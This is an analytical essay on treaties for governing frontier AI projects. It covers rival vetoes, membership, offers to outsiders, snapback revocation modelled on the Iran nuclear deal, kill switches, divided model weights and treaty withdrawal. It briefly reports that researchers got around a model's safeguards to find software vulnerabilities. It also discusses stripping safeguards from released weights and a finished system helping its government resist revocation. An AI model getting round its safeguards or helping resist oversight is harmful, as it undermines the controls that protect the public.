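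The IMF has had similar bargains. When Congress approved the 2010 reforms, it required the American government to seek the repeal of an exemption that had allowed very large loans to Greece, and the IMF repealed it the next month. While the reforms were still waiting for Congress, an article published by the World Economic Forum suggested carrying out part of them first. This might have temporarily taken the American share of the votes below 15 per cent, too low to block decisions that need an 85 per cent majority. The article therefore proposed that the IMF's governors promise not to consider any such decision without American consent. The United States would have kept its veto in practice in return for letting the other members go ahead.

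The earlier model of the threat gives a rough idea of what a rival might demand for consenting to an AI project. With the original numbers, the rival expects to lose 40 if it leaves the project alone and 35 if it attacks, because sabotage halves the 40 to 20 but adds a loss of 15. It should therefore drop the threat in return for terms worth a little more than 5 to it. A veto over approval alone does not change this, since the builder can go ahead without approval. But if the project cannot run without the rival's consent, the rival can refuse and lose nothing, so the least it will accept rises from 5 to 40.

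Suppose the project would be worth 100 to the builder. If the builder stays outside the body and the rival attacks, it can expect 50. It would do better to join and pay the rival 40 not to use its veto, which leaves 60. If a second rival had the same veto and also demanded 40, joining would leave only 20. The builder would then stay outside, where it could expect 25 even if both rivals attacked and each had an even chance of success. The example assumes the builder must satisfy each rival separately. Terms that reduce the danger to all the rivals, such as joint control, would take less from the builder in total than separate payments.

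The founders could also limit what a veto covers. They might allow a veto over starting a project but not over punishing a breach, as Baruch sought in 1946. Or they might reverse the default, as a snapback does, so that restrictions return unless members agree to prevent it. They could also require two refusals to block a project, so that no single government could demand concessions in return for its consent. China would then need a partner it could count on in every important vote. Russia is the most likely partner, but it could demand concessions from China for its support or accept a better offer from the builder.

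## Membership and what outsiders receive

A state can use a veto only if the founders let it join. They cannot admit every country on equal terms, so they have to decide whose absence would do the most damage and what to offer the states they leave out.

### Who has to be inside

The most important states to include are those that can disable the project. For an American project these are mainly China and Russia, and for a Chinese project mainly the United States. If China and Russia would both sabotage an American project, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the project would survive a quarter of the time. If one of them joins and drops its threat, the project survives half the time, and if both do, it is safe from them. The second rival to join adds twice as much to the project's chance of survival as the first, so it can ask for more. Each would therefore prefer to join last,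 which is a good reason to negotiate with both at once.

The states that control the supply of chips come next, because they can deny hardware to an unauthorized project. Many already work with the United States, which signed an accord with its partners in November 2026 under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chips, critical minerals and energy. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect*, the signatories promised stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of AI technology. This group could supply most of a consortium's founders, but it exists largely to reduce its members' dependence on China, which has its own leverage through rare earths. Countries with plenty of electricity have less influence, because a builder can usually put its data centres elsewhere.

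Most other countries can neither stop a project nor supply it, but they can host a secret one. Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). A secret frontier project could get computing power the same way, so enforcing a ban would require help from countries with no AI industry. Their governments would also help decide whether a saboteur faced sanctions.

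### China, Russia and Taiwan

Admitting China would remove the most capable saboteur of an American project and its strongest competitor, but the United States would have to share what its export controls are meant to deny. Under a rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, exporters now need a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies access to more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains. The rule treats Russian, Iranian and North Korean companies the same way. It also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Singapore, the suggested home of MAGIC. The department will review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so it could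 approve chips for a joint project without changing the rule, though doing so would reverse the policy behind it.

Russia would bring few chips and little money. Its main contribution would be to leave the project alone, and the other members would in effect be rewarding it for that. European governments would find this hard to accept while Russia is at war with Ukraine, and North Korea might conclude that it can win concessions by threatening data centres. The members could offer Russia a narrower deal, with inspectors and a security guarantee but no share in the technology. They would give up less, though the deal might not satisfy a government that expects AI to weaken its nuclear deterrent.

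Taiwan's factories make it more useful to a consortium than most of the proposed founders, but China would probably refuse to belong to one that treated Taiwan as an equal state. The draft treaty that MacAskill wrote for Forethought therefore invites Taiwan to join later as "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan and China already belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum on similar terms. However, Taiwan's importance to the chip supply is one reason other countries have to defend it, so Taiwan would be less safe if the members built factories elsewhere to make the project safer.

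MacAskill has not fully settled what he wants from China. He encourages it to join, but he also says the United States would benefit from other countries' promises not to supply states that are not in good standing, potentially including China and Russia.

### What a rival could be offered

The founders can offer a rival several things, whether or not it becomes a full member. Most of them lower the rival's expected loss if the project succeeds, but the builder could take nearly all of them back.

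| Offer | Effect on the rival's fear | What the builder could do later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits | Reduces the fear of economic decline | Freeze the payments |
| Use of the models | Helps its economy and perhaps its defences keep up | Close the accounts |
| Resident staff | Gives early warning of a bid for dominance | Expel them |
| Data centres on its soil | Gives it hardware to seize or shut down | Move the work elsewhere |
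| Copies of the model weights | Ends the builder's monopoly on that model | Withhold the next model |
| Pledge to respect its sovereignty | Helps little if it cannot punish a breach | Break the pledge |

Resident staff may be more useful than their weak legal position suggests, because expelling them would warn rival states. A rival that trusts it will get this warning can wait before acting. But the staff must be able to understand what they see, and engineers skilled enough to notice a secret training run could also bring its methods back to their own countries.

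Hosting a project's data centres protects a rival country only to the extent that the project depends on them. If the country hosts a tenth of the project's computing power, shutting it down leaves the builder with nine-tenths. Hosting also gives little protection once the model is trained, because running it takes far less hardware than training it did.

### "Good standing" in MacAskill's draft

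MacAskill's draft treaty contains the most detailed offer to outsiders. A country outside the consortium is in good standing if it has verifiably kept to the consortium's limit on training runs and has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members.

In return, a country in good standing receives a share of the profits. It can buy access to models that the consortium has opened to general use, and it can trade in products developed by AI. The members also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty and to give it a fair share of "newly-valuable resources", a term MacAskill does not define. A country not in good standing gets none of this and loses all AI-related trade.

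The ban on aggression works almost like an exemption clause, since a rival that sabotaged the project would lose the benefits. But it needs more careful drafting, because the United States has accused both China and Russia of many cyberattacks, and on a literal reading neither could ever qualify. The treaty would need to give the ban a start date and specify whether hacking to gather intelligence counts as an attack.

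China would also receive very little money. MacAskill would divide the 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing half equally and half by population. If every country except the nine founders qualified, China would get just under 1 per cent of the total equity. Losing AI trade would give China a much stronger reason to comply. But only members may buy frontier chips, so a non-member without a chip industry would become steadily less able to fall back on building its own system if the promises failed.

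The consortium decides by a two-thirds vote whether a country is in good standing, and an outsider would have no court to appeal to. MacAskill does not specify whether it takes two-thirds to grant good standing or to revoke it. If it takes two-thirds to grant it, the United States could exclude China on its own. If it takes two-thirds to revoke it, China would be safer, except in the early years, when the United States might hold two-thirds of the votes itself.

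Enforcing the consortium's agreements also requires two-thirds of the votes. If the United States used the system against another country's sovereignty, the other members could not formally respond without American consent. The pledge would therefore be weakest against the member most able to break it. An independent panel with fixed criteria would make the offer more believable, although the United States would be reluctant to let such a panel judge its conduct.

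### Why possession is dangerous

Copies of the model weights would reassure a rival more than anything else in the table, because the builder could not switch them off, but the builder also could not control what the rival did with them. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A customer who buys access gets whichever version the company chooses, whereas a government with the weights could remove the safeguards itself or pass the model to an ally.

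Handing out copies of the model also makes theft more likely. If thieves had a 5 per cent chance of stealing any given copy in a year, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of stealing at least one of ten separately guarded copies in that year.

MacAskill's plan to divide the model's weights among the founders would spread control without spreading the capability. But any two-thirds of the founders could unlock the model, so if China joined as a tenth founder, seven of the other nine could unlock it without China. The plan would reassure China only if the model could not run without China's part of the weights, which would give China a veto.

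The builder could also hand over weights after a delay. A one-year delay would keep the rival about a year behind, which it might tolerate while progress was slow. If AI research sped up tenfold, the same delay would put the rival ten years behind at today's pace, and the builder would have to shorten the delay just when its lead became most valuable.

### Iran's share in Eurodif

If it is too dangerous for a rival to possess the technology itself, the rival has to rely on shares and promised supplies, as Iran did with Eurodif. The company enriched uranium in France for its partners Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain. Only France had access to the enrichment technology, and French law alone governed the plant. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out that this limited the risk of diversion but left the other partners without information they needed to judge investments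 in new technology.

In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the Eurodif plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the plant's output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. It held its stake through a 40 per cent share of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, according to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

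After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new leaders had little interest in nuclear power. They cancelled the agreement, stopped paying and demanded the loan back, while France wanted compensation for the cancelled orders. The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion, including interest, and kept its indirect shares. By then Iran wanted the uranium, but France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. Iran was already under Western sanctions, and Eurodif never sent it any fuel.

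Iran cancelled first, so France was only partly to blame. Even so, Iran has used France's refusal to argue that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself. Iran remained a shareholder and got its money back after twelve years, but its stake gave it no way to make the plant supply it. That refund was tolerable for a country that had lost reactor fuel, but one like it would be of little use to a country that had closed its AI laboratories and then lost access to a superintelligence.

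### The IAEA's fuel bank

The IAEA's fuel bank was designed to make fuel supply depend less on politics. The agency owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in the Kazakh city of Oskemen, which it says is enough to power a large city for three years. Donors including the United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates contributed $150 million. Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk, but The Diplomat (2019) notes that Russia owns that uranium.

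A country can buy uranium from the bank when exceptional circumstances have cut off fuel for a nuclear power plant and it cannot buy any elsewhere. The Director General checks the request against criteria that the IAEA Board approved in advance, and keeps the Board informed. No supplier has to agree, and the members do not vote on each case. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking and may use the uranium only as reactor fuel, under safeguards. It keeps its right to build its own fuel plants.

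Politics can still interfere with supply. A country does not qualify if the Board is considering a problem with its safeguards, which rules out Iran. The governments with most reason to distrust foreign suppliers are therefore among the least likely to get help. The bank is also in a landlocked country, Kazakhstan, and The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium* reports that the IAEA thanked Russia and China for their cooperation when it stocked the bank. Nobody has tested the system in a crisis. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the company that stores the uranium, no country had asked for any.

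For AI, a neutral organization could keep chips and a copy of a recent model, and run the model for any government that had lost access without breaking its own commitments. This would protect companies and hospitals from a sudden cutoff. But while uranium delivered in 2019 still works, a model of that age would be almost useless, so the builder would have to keep sending new versions and could quietly stop. The reserve also wouldn't prevent the builder from using a better model to dominate others.

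### The American suspension of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and included no details of the national security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

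The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same ones, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organizations. These included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating over other Mythos partners, including foreign ones. Access to both models returned the next day, after Fable's users had been without it for nineteen days.

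The order affected America's allies as well as its rivals. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin concluded that Europe needs its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete, and wanted contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

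This case is limited evidence about a treaty, because Anthropic was selling a commercial service and no government had promised other countries access. An international agreement might have delayed the order or given the government more to lose by issuing it. The quick reversal also suggests that cutting off so many customers is hard to sustain. But Anthropic wanted to keep serving its users and could not, so a company can keep a promise of access only if its government allows it. A nineteen-day interruption that would inconvenience an office could be decisive for a state that relied on the model for its defences during a crisis.

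The government has since remained involved in deciding who gets new models. The Next Web (2026) reported that on the day the government partly restored Mythos, OpenAI released its own flagship to partners the administration had approved one by one. By October the administration had a framework for such releases but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until that is clear, an American company cannot credibly promise a foreign government access to its next model.

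## Conditions, revocation and snapback

A government that cannot rely on promised access will want a way to end a project's authorization if the builder breaks its promise, but the builder will want the authorization to be hard to end because it cannot easily recover what it has spent on chips and data centres.

### How an authorization could end

No AI treaty has settled these terms, so the table shows one possible arrangement.

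| Form | Who acts | Evidence | Builder's right of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Nobody, because the authorization ends on a set date | The inspection record, if the builder applies for renewal | A hearing before the renewal vote |
| Approval by stages | The builder, by asking to begin the next stage | Test results from the last stage | It can answer objections and apply again |
| Suspension | The chief inspector | Reasonable suspicion of a serious breach | A hearing within days, after the work has stopped |
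| Partial withdrawal | The members, by vote | A confirmed breach in one activity | A written reply before the vote |
| Full revocation | The members, by vote or through a snapback after a complaint | A confirmed breach that could bring dominance or loss of control | A written reply, an independent opinion and a hearing |

The form of an authorization determines who benefits from deadlock. If members cannot agree on whether a project should continue, a fixed-term authorization expires and the project stops, whereas an authorization with no end date lets it continue. Approval by stages has the advantage of adjusting to the speed of research, because permission for one training run covers only that run.

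Suspension has to come before the builder's reply, because a training run might finish while the two sides argue. An inspector could order it on reasonable suspicion, provided the order lapsed after, say, fourteen days unless the members extended it. A mistaken suspension would waste about $27 million a day if the project's chips cost $50 billion and last five years.

Partial withdrawal would do less damage than full revocation, and members would probably use it more readily. If a builder broke its limits on automated research, for example, members might stop that research but let the builder go on selling its existing model.

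A right of reply does little for a builder that does not know the evidence against it. When the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, it gave no details of its concern, so the company had little to answer. A rival's evidence may come from a spy inside the laboratory, in which case the rival will not show it to the builder. The treaty could allow inspections based on secret intelligence but allow revocation only on what the inspectors found. This would protect the rival's source and make a fabricated charge less useful. Refusing or delaying an inspection would also have to count as a breach, or the builder could clear the site before the inspectors arrived.

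### The snapback in the Iran deal

The best-known snapback is in the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief from the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, whose main text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Western governments wanted to be able to restore the Council's sanctions if Iran cheated, but they expected Russia or China to veto any new resolution to do so.

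Under the JCPOA, a participant that suspected a breach could complain to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once then had another 15 days. The Commission had 5 more days to consider the board's opinion, which was not binding. A state that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance", and this started a 30-day clock. The procedure took about 65 days, unless the participants agreed to extend the early steps.

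Within the 30 days, the Council had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one in the first ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the resolution passed, six earlier resolutions would apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions alone by complaining and then vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this. Germany has no veto, so if it complained alone, it would need a permanent member to veto the resolution or at least seven members not to vote for it.

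Iran had few protections in this procedure. The complaining state did not need a finding by IAEA inspectors, and the Council promised only to take the advisory board's opinion into account. That state could halt the process by reporting that the issue was settled. Iran warned that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments under the deal.

### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

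The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after it had left the deal. On 14 August it asked the Council to extend an expiring arms embargo on Iran, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days later it notified the Council of Iranian non-performance, arguing that it could still do so because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen members objected, and neither Indonesia nor Niger, which held the presidency in August and September respectively, put forward the resolution that would have forced a vote. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored it. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

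Britain, France and Germany had a stronger case because they had stayed in the deal. By 2025 Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits on enrichment. The three governments offered to delay the snapback by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not meet these terms, and they triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025.

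On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions for six months failed by the same count, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. The first resolution fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. But the outcome still depended on the Council voting on whether to keep the sanctions lifted rather than whether to restore them, because Russia or China would surely have vetoed a resolution to restore them.

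The Europeans also faced a deadline, because the power to restore sanctions would have expired with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Such a deadline gives a complainant a reason to act while it still can, even when more talks might help.

### A snapback that three governments reject

Russia and China argue that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule and that no sanctions survive it, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. The resolution cancels the expiry if a snapback has taken place, so the argument depends on whether the Europeans had the right to trigger one. Iran's envoy told the General Assembly in October 2026 that they did not, because they had broken their own commitments under the deal. He added that the Council's failure to act in September 2025 could not make an invalid procedure valid, as the Iranian newspaper Kayhan reports.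 A reversed vote is open to this objection because it restores sanctions when a resolution fails, so the Council never adopts anything that confirms they are back.

The dispute has since spread to enforcement. In September 2026, a day after the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council, Russia and China opposed reviving the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that monitors breaches, although eleven members voted for it and two abstained (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). The snapback had restored the resolutions that imposed the sanctions, but not Resolution 2224, which had last extended the panel's mandate. Extending it again therefore required an ordinary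 vote, which Russia and China could veto.

Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member but concedes, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, that the panel will no longer operate and that the Council's work will be harder. The United States plans an independent panel of willing countries, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), though its ambassador, Mike Waltz, did not explain how the panel would work. Waltz also accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, which would mean that Iran's most important arms supplier is ignoring the restored sanctions.

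The Council met on 27 October to discuss Iran despite Russian and Chinese objections, because procedural votes cannot be vetoed, according to Al-Ahed, a Lebanese news site close to Hezbollah. Inspectors had left Iran after American and Israeli strikes in June 2025. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports that in November the three countries jointly told the IAEA Board that inspections could fully resume only after hostilities and all threats of further attack had ended. In AI terms, Iran wants exemption from threats before inspection, whereas most plans for authorization assume that inspection comes first.

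### Copying the design for AI

Resolution 2231 expressly sets no precedent for other countries, but AI negotiators could still borrow its snapback method if they had restrictions to restore. The Security Council had six earlier resolutions against Iran to restore, whereas no international ban on frontier AI exists. If a treaty banned frontier projects and exempted one, revoking the exemption would put that project back under the ban. But if the treaty only protected a project from interference, the builder would lose that protection on revocation and still be free to continue.

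The builder would also be far more powerful than Iran, which accepted the snapback clause to escape sanctions it was already under. An exact copy of the clause would let China end an American project alone, by complaining and then casting a veto, and the United States would be very unlikely to agree to that. The treaty could instead require complaints from two members, or a finding by inspectors, before the countdown starts. Either change would make abuse harder but give the rival less control.

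The Iranian case suggests other improvements. The treaty should specify whether a member can still file a complaint after withdrawing or breaking its own promises, and a court or arbitrator should settle any dispute about this within days. The inspectors' mandate and budget should continue after revocation without another vote. Even with these provisions, a treaty cannot make a great power enforce restrictions that it considers illegal.

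Some parts of Resolution 2231 deserve copying as they stand. It let trade continue after a snapback if the trade made Iran's programme safer, as with the redesign of the Arak reactor or the export of surplus enriched uranium. An AI treaty could likewise permit work to secure model weights or repair a dangerous fault. The resolution also made purchases easy to approve. If the Joint Commission recommended a nuclear sale to Iran, the sale could go ahead unless the Council rejected it within five working days. A similar rule for replacement chips would stop a single member from delaying every delivery to an authorized project.

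### Whether 65 days is fast enough

A common measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a system completes in 50% of attempts. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. METR, the research organization that developed the measure, considers its current tests unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, so the trend is uncertain for the newest systems.

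If task horizons double every 120 days, they grow by about 45 per cent during the 65-day procedure. A laboratory whose best system could handle eight-hour tasks when a rival complained would have one that could handle tasks of almost twelve hours when the authorization ended. This seems tolerable. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, horizons would double every twelve days and grow about fortyfold during the procedure. The same laboratory would then end with a system that could handle tasks that take a person about eight weeks.

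How much harm the delay does depends on whether the builder keeps working in the meantime. Aarne and Petrie offer a way to think about this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Suppose that keeping to an agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an open race is worth W, and losing the race is worth nothing. A race ends in catastrophe for everyone with probability p. Otherwise, the side that breaks the agreement first wins with probability w. Breaking the agreement pays only if

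W(1 − p)w > 1.

If W, the value of winning, is 1.5 and p is 0.1, a builder gains from cheating only if w, its chance of winning, is above about 0.74. In an even race w would be 0.5, so a builder has little reason to cheat if its rivals find out and respond at once. Letting it train for 65 more days would raise w. The danger is greater when winning is worth more, because the threshold falls to about 0.56 if W is 2. It is therefore more important to suspend the work as soon as inspectors find good evidence of a breach than to shorten the hearings that follow. At $27 million a day, a 65-day suspension would cost the builder about $1.8 billion, so the treaty should make a state that complained in bad faith pay compensation.

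### Revocation after the model exists

Revocation can stop a training run, but a finished model is very hard to take back. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch the builder delete the official copies, but they could not be sure that no others existed.

Members could still stop sales of the model, cut off new chips and close the largest data centres. A hidden copy on a few dozen chips would be far less useful than one running across several large data centres, and the builder could not easily train a successor. But the engineers would still know how to build the system, and the builder's government might refuse to close any data centres. By then, the system might be helping that government resist.

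The sanctions on Iran have a similar limit. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, Iran has accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the IAEA cannot verify how much there is now or where it is. The restored resolutions order Iran to stop enriching uranium, but they did not remove the uranium it had already enriched. A treaty on AI should therefore impose its hardest tests before and during training, when withdrawing permission can still prevent the model from existing.

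### Off-switches and divided weights

Physical controls might make revocation effective even after that point. Hendrycks and colleagues list "joint off-switches" as a multilateral form of sabotage but do not explain in that passage how one would work.

Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, every data centre in the consortium would have a kill switch, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to it. The model weights would also be divided, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. His draft treaty contains neither safeguard, so negotiators would have to add both.

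MacAskill does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If any of the nine could, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake or out of spite, the chance of at least one needless shutdown each year would be about 17 per cent. If six had to agree, needless shutdowns would be rare, but the United States and three allies could keep a dangerous project running.

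An ordinary switch would also depend on a connection that the host country could cut. Half of the data centres would be on American territory, where American soldiers could remove the switches. In a safer design, chips would stop unless they kept receiving permission to run, so cutting the connection would shut the data centre down. Aarne and Petrie's operating licences for chips could work this way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that groups of states could use such licences to disable much of one another's computing power, and describe the result as a less explosive version of MAIM. They do not expect states to use this power often. Its purpose would be to give states that had fallen behind some leverage to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology.

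A government might secretly bypass such controls. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on inspection alone may be more stable, since the other side could respond to cheating at once.

The founders could divide control of the weights by encrypting them and splitting the key into nine parts, so that any six parts would reconstruct the key and five would reveal nothing. They could then revoke access by refusing to supply their parts the next time the model had to start. However, a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer at that moment might copy them. The protection would be strongest if the model ran only on sealed hardware and needed the key again every few days.

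The United States could also train the model again. If the original run had taken six months on all the consortium's chips, a second run would take about a year on the American half. The other founders would have that long to respond, or less if training had become more efficient.

These controls would reassure the founders more than they would reassure China or Russia, which would hold neither a switch nor a part of the key. If China had its own switch, it could use it like a veto and demand the same large concessions for leaving the project running, unless the switch worked only after inspectors had confirmed a breach.

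### When revocation is too easy

An authorization that rivals can easily revoke is worth much less to the builder. An authorization with a 5 per cent chance each year of being revoked without good cause has a 77 per cent chance of lasting through a five-year project. At 20 per cent a year, the chance falls to 33 per cent. Investors would demand higher returns or stay away, and the builder might harden its data centres and hide a copy of the weights in case the exemption ended. Rivals that discovered these preparations would take them as evidence of bad faith.

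To reassure investors, Resolution 2231 ruled out retroactive penalties for business that had been legal at the time. But contracts signed before a snapback could continue only if the restored sanctions allowed them. A company that had built half a factory could therefore escape punishment for that work but be unable to finish it. Investors in an AI project would want more protection, such as compensation if members revoked an authorization and an independent panel later found no breach.

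Making revocation harder does not necessarily bring back the threat of sabotage. In the earlier example, attacking is worth 20 to the rival. If revocation would avert a share v of the loss the rival expects from the project, attacking is worth only 20(1 − v). If an attack would also cause the rival losses of 15, the rival drops the threat once v is above a quarter. A procedure that demanded solid proof and missed many real breaches might still be good enough, provided the rival believed it would work in the worst cases.

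A rival might also seek revocation as a pretext for an attack it already wanted to make. Revocation, like a refused application, would win the attacker some sympathy abroad, so an attack might become worthwhile even though the project was no more dangerous than before. A rival able to trigger a snapback alone could remove the legal obstacle to its own attack.

After revoking a builder's authorization, the treaty could continue to forbid attacks on the builder if it stopped work and let inspectors stay, and remove that protection only if it carried on. Similarly, the snapback in Resolution 2231 restored sanctions on Iran under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of force, so it gave nobody permission to bomb Iran. A rival could still claim that an AI builder was continuing in secret, so the inspectors would have to stay long enough to check.

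## Whether an authorization outlasts a change of government

Under international law a treaty binds the state, so a change of government does not end it, but an authorization could still fail afterwards. The host's new government might send home the inspectors, who can stay only with its consent, or leave the arrangement and free the project from its conditions. A rival's new government might stop honouring the exemption and resume preparations to sabotage the project. A member might also remain in the arrangement but stop paying, reporting or following the rules.

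A host that leaves a treaty usually has to announce it, but a rival that resumes covert sabotage will not, so the builder might find out only when a training run fails. If a member quietly stops complying, the others will quickly notice its unpaid bills but may take months to agree that it has broken the rules.

The builder needs the exemption mainly until its project succeeds, which might take a few years, but the rival needs the builder's promises about the finished system to hold indefinitely. There might be one presidential election before an American project is completed, but a guarantee to China would have to hold through every election after that.

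### Leaving a treaty under international law

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. The United States never ratified it but largely accepts it as customary law. A state may leave a treaty as its terms allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Omitting the clause from an AI treaty would therefore do little to prevent withdrawal, since a government that wanted to leave would claim an implied right.

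Any party may also suspend its own obligations if another party's serious breach "radically changes the position of every party". This rule would suit an AI treaty, because nobody could expect the other licensees to hold back while one trained a forbidden system. But it would also help a new government that was looking for an excuse to stop complying. The convention normally requires three months' notice, but it makes an exception for special urgency, which every government in an AI race would claim.

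A party can also leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. A sudden jump in AI capability would not qualify under a treaty on superintelligence, because the parties would have foreseen it.

Ending a treaty does not cancel rights that states have already gained by carrying it out. A rival could therefore legally keep any profits or shares it had received before the host left, which is a reason to ask for them early. Ending a treaty also does not remove duties that exist independently of it, so the UN Charter would still forbid a missile strike on a data centre after an exemption ended.

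### What an American president can end alone

How easily the United States can leave an agreement depends partly on how it joined. *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, a May 2018 Congressional Research Service report, describes the main forms. In American usage, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement rests on a law passed by ordinary majorities in both houses, and a sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. All three bind the country under international law. A government can drop a nonbinding political commitment at any time without breaking that law.

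US presidents can end sole executive agreements and political commitments alone, and few lawyers dispute this. Lawyers disagree more about agreements that Congress approved. The Constitution sets out how the president makes treaties but not how the country leaves them. In the nineteenth century presidents consistently withdrew from treaties together with Congress or the Senate, but during the twentieth it became normal for them to withdraw alone.

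The Supreme Court left the question open in *Goldwater v. Carter*. President Carter had announced that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan so that he could establish relations with Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district court ruled that Carter needed the approval of the Senate or of both houses, and an appeals court reversed this. In December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, and the treaty ended. Four justices thought the case raised a political question that courts should not answer, and a fifth thought it was premature because the Senate had not formally opposed the president.

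Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that under the mainstream legal view, a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress (*What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, 2026). *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an article in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, argues that Congress should take part in withdrawing from any agreement it had a considerable part in making. But a rival should assume that any future president could withdraw alone.

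### How six agreements ended

The table compares agreements that a party left or has given notice to leave.

| Agreement | Legal form | What happened | Notice | Time in the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Political commitment | Collapsed in late 2002 | None | 8 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Treaty with Senate consent | United States left in 2002 | 6 months | 30 years |
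| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Treaty | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 | 1 day, by its own count | 17 years |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | United States left in 2018 | None | Under 3 years |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Executive agreement | United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left in 2026 | 1 year each time | 4 years, then almost 5 |
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Treaty with Senate consent | United States due to leave in February 2027 | 1 year | 34 years |

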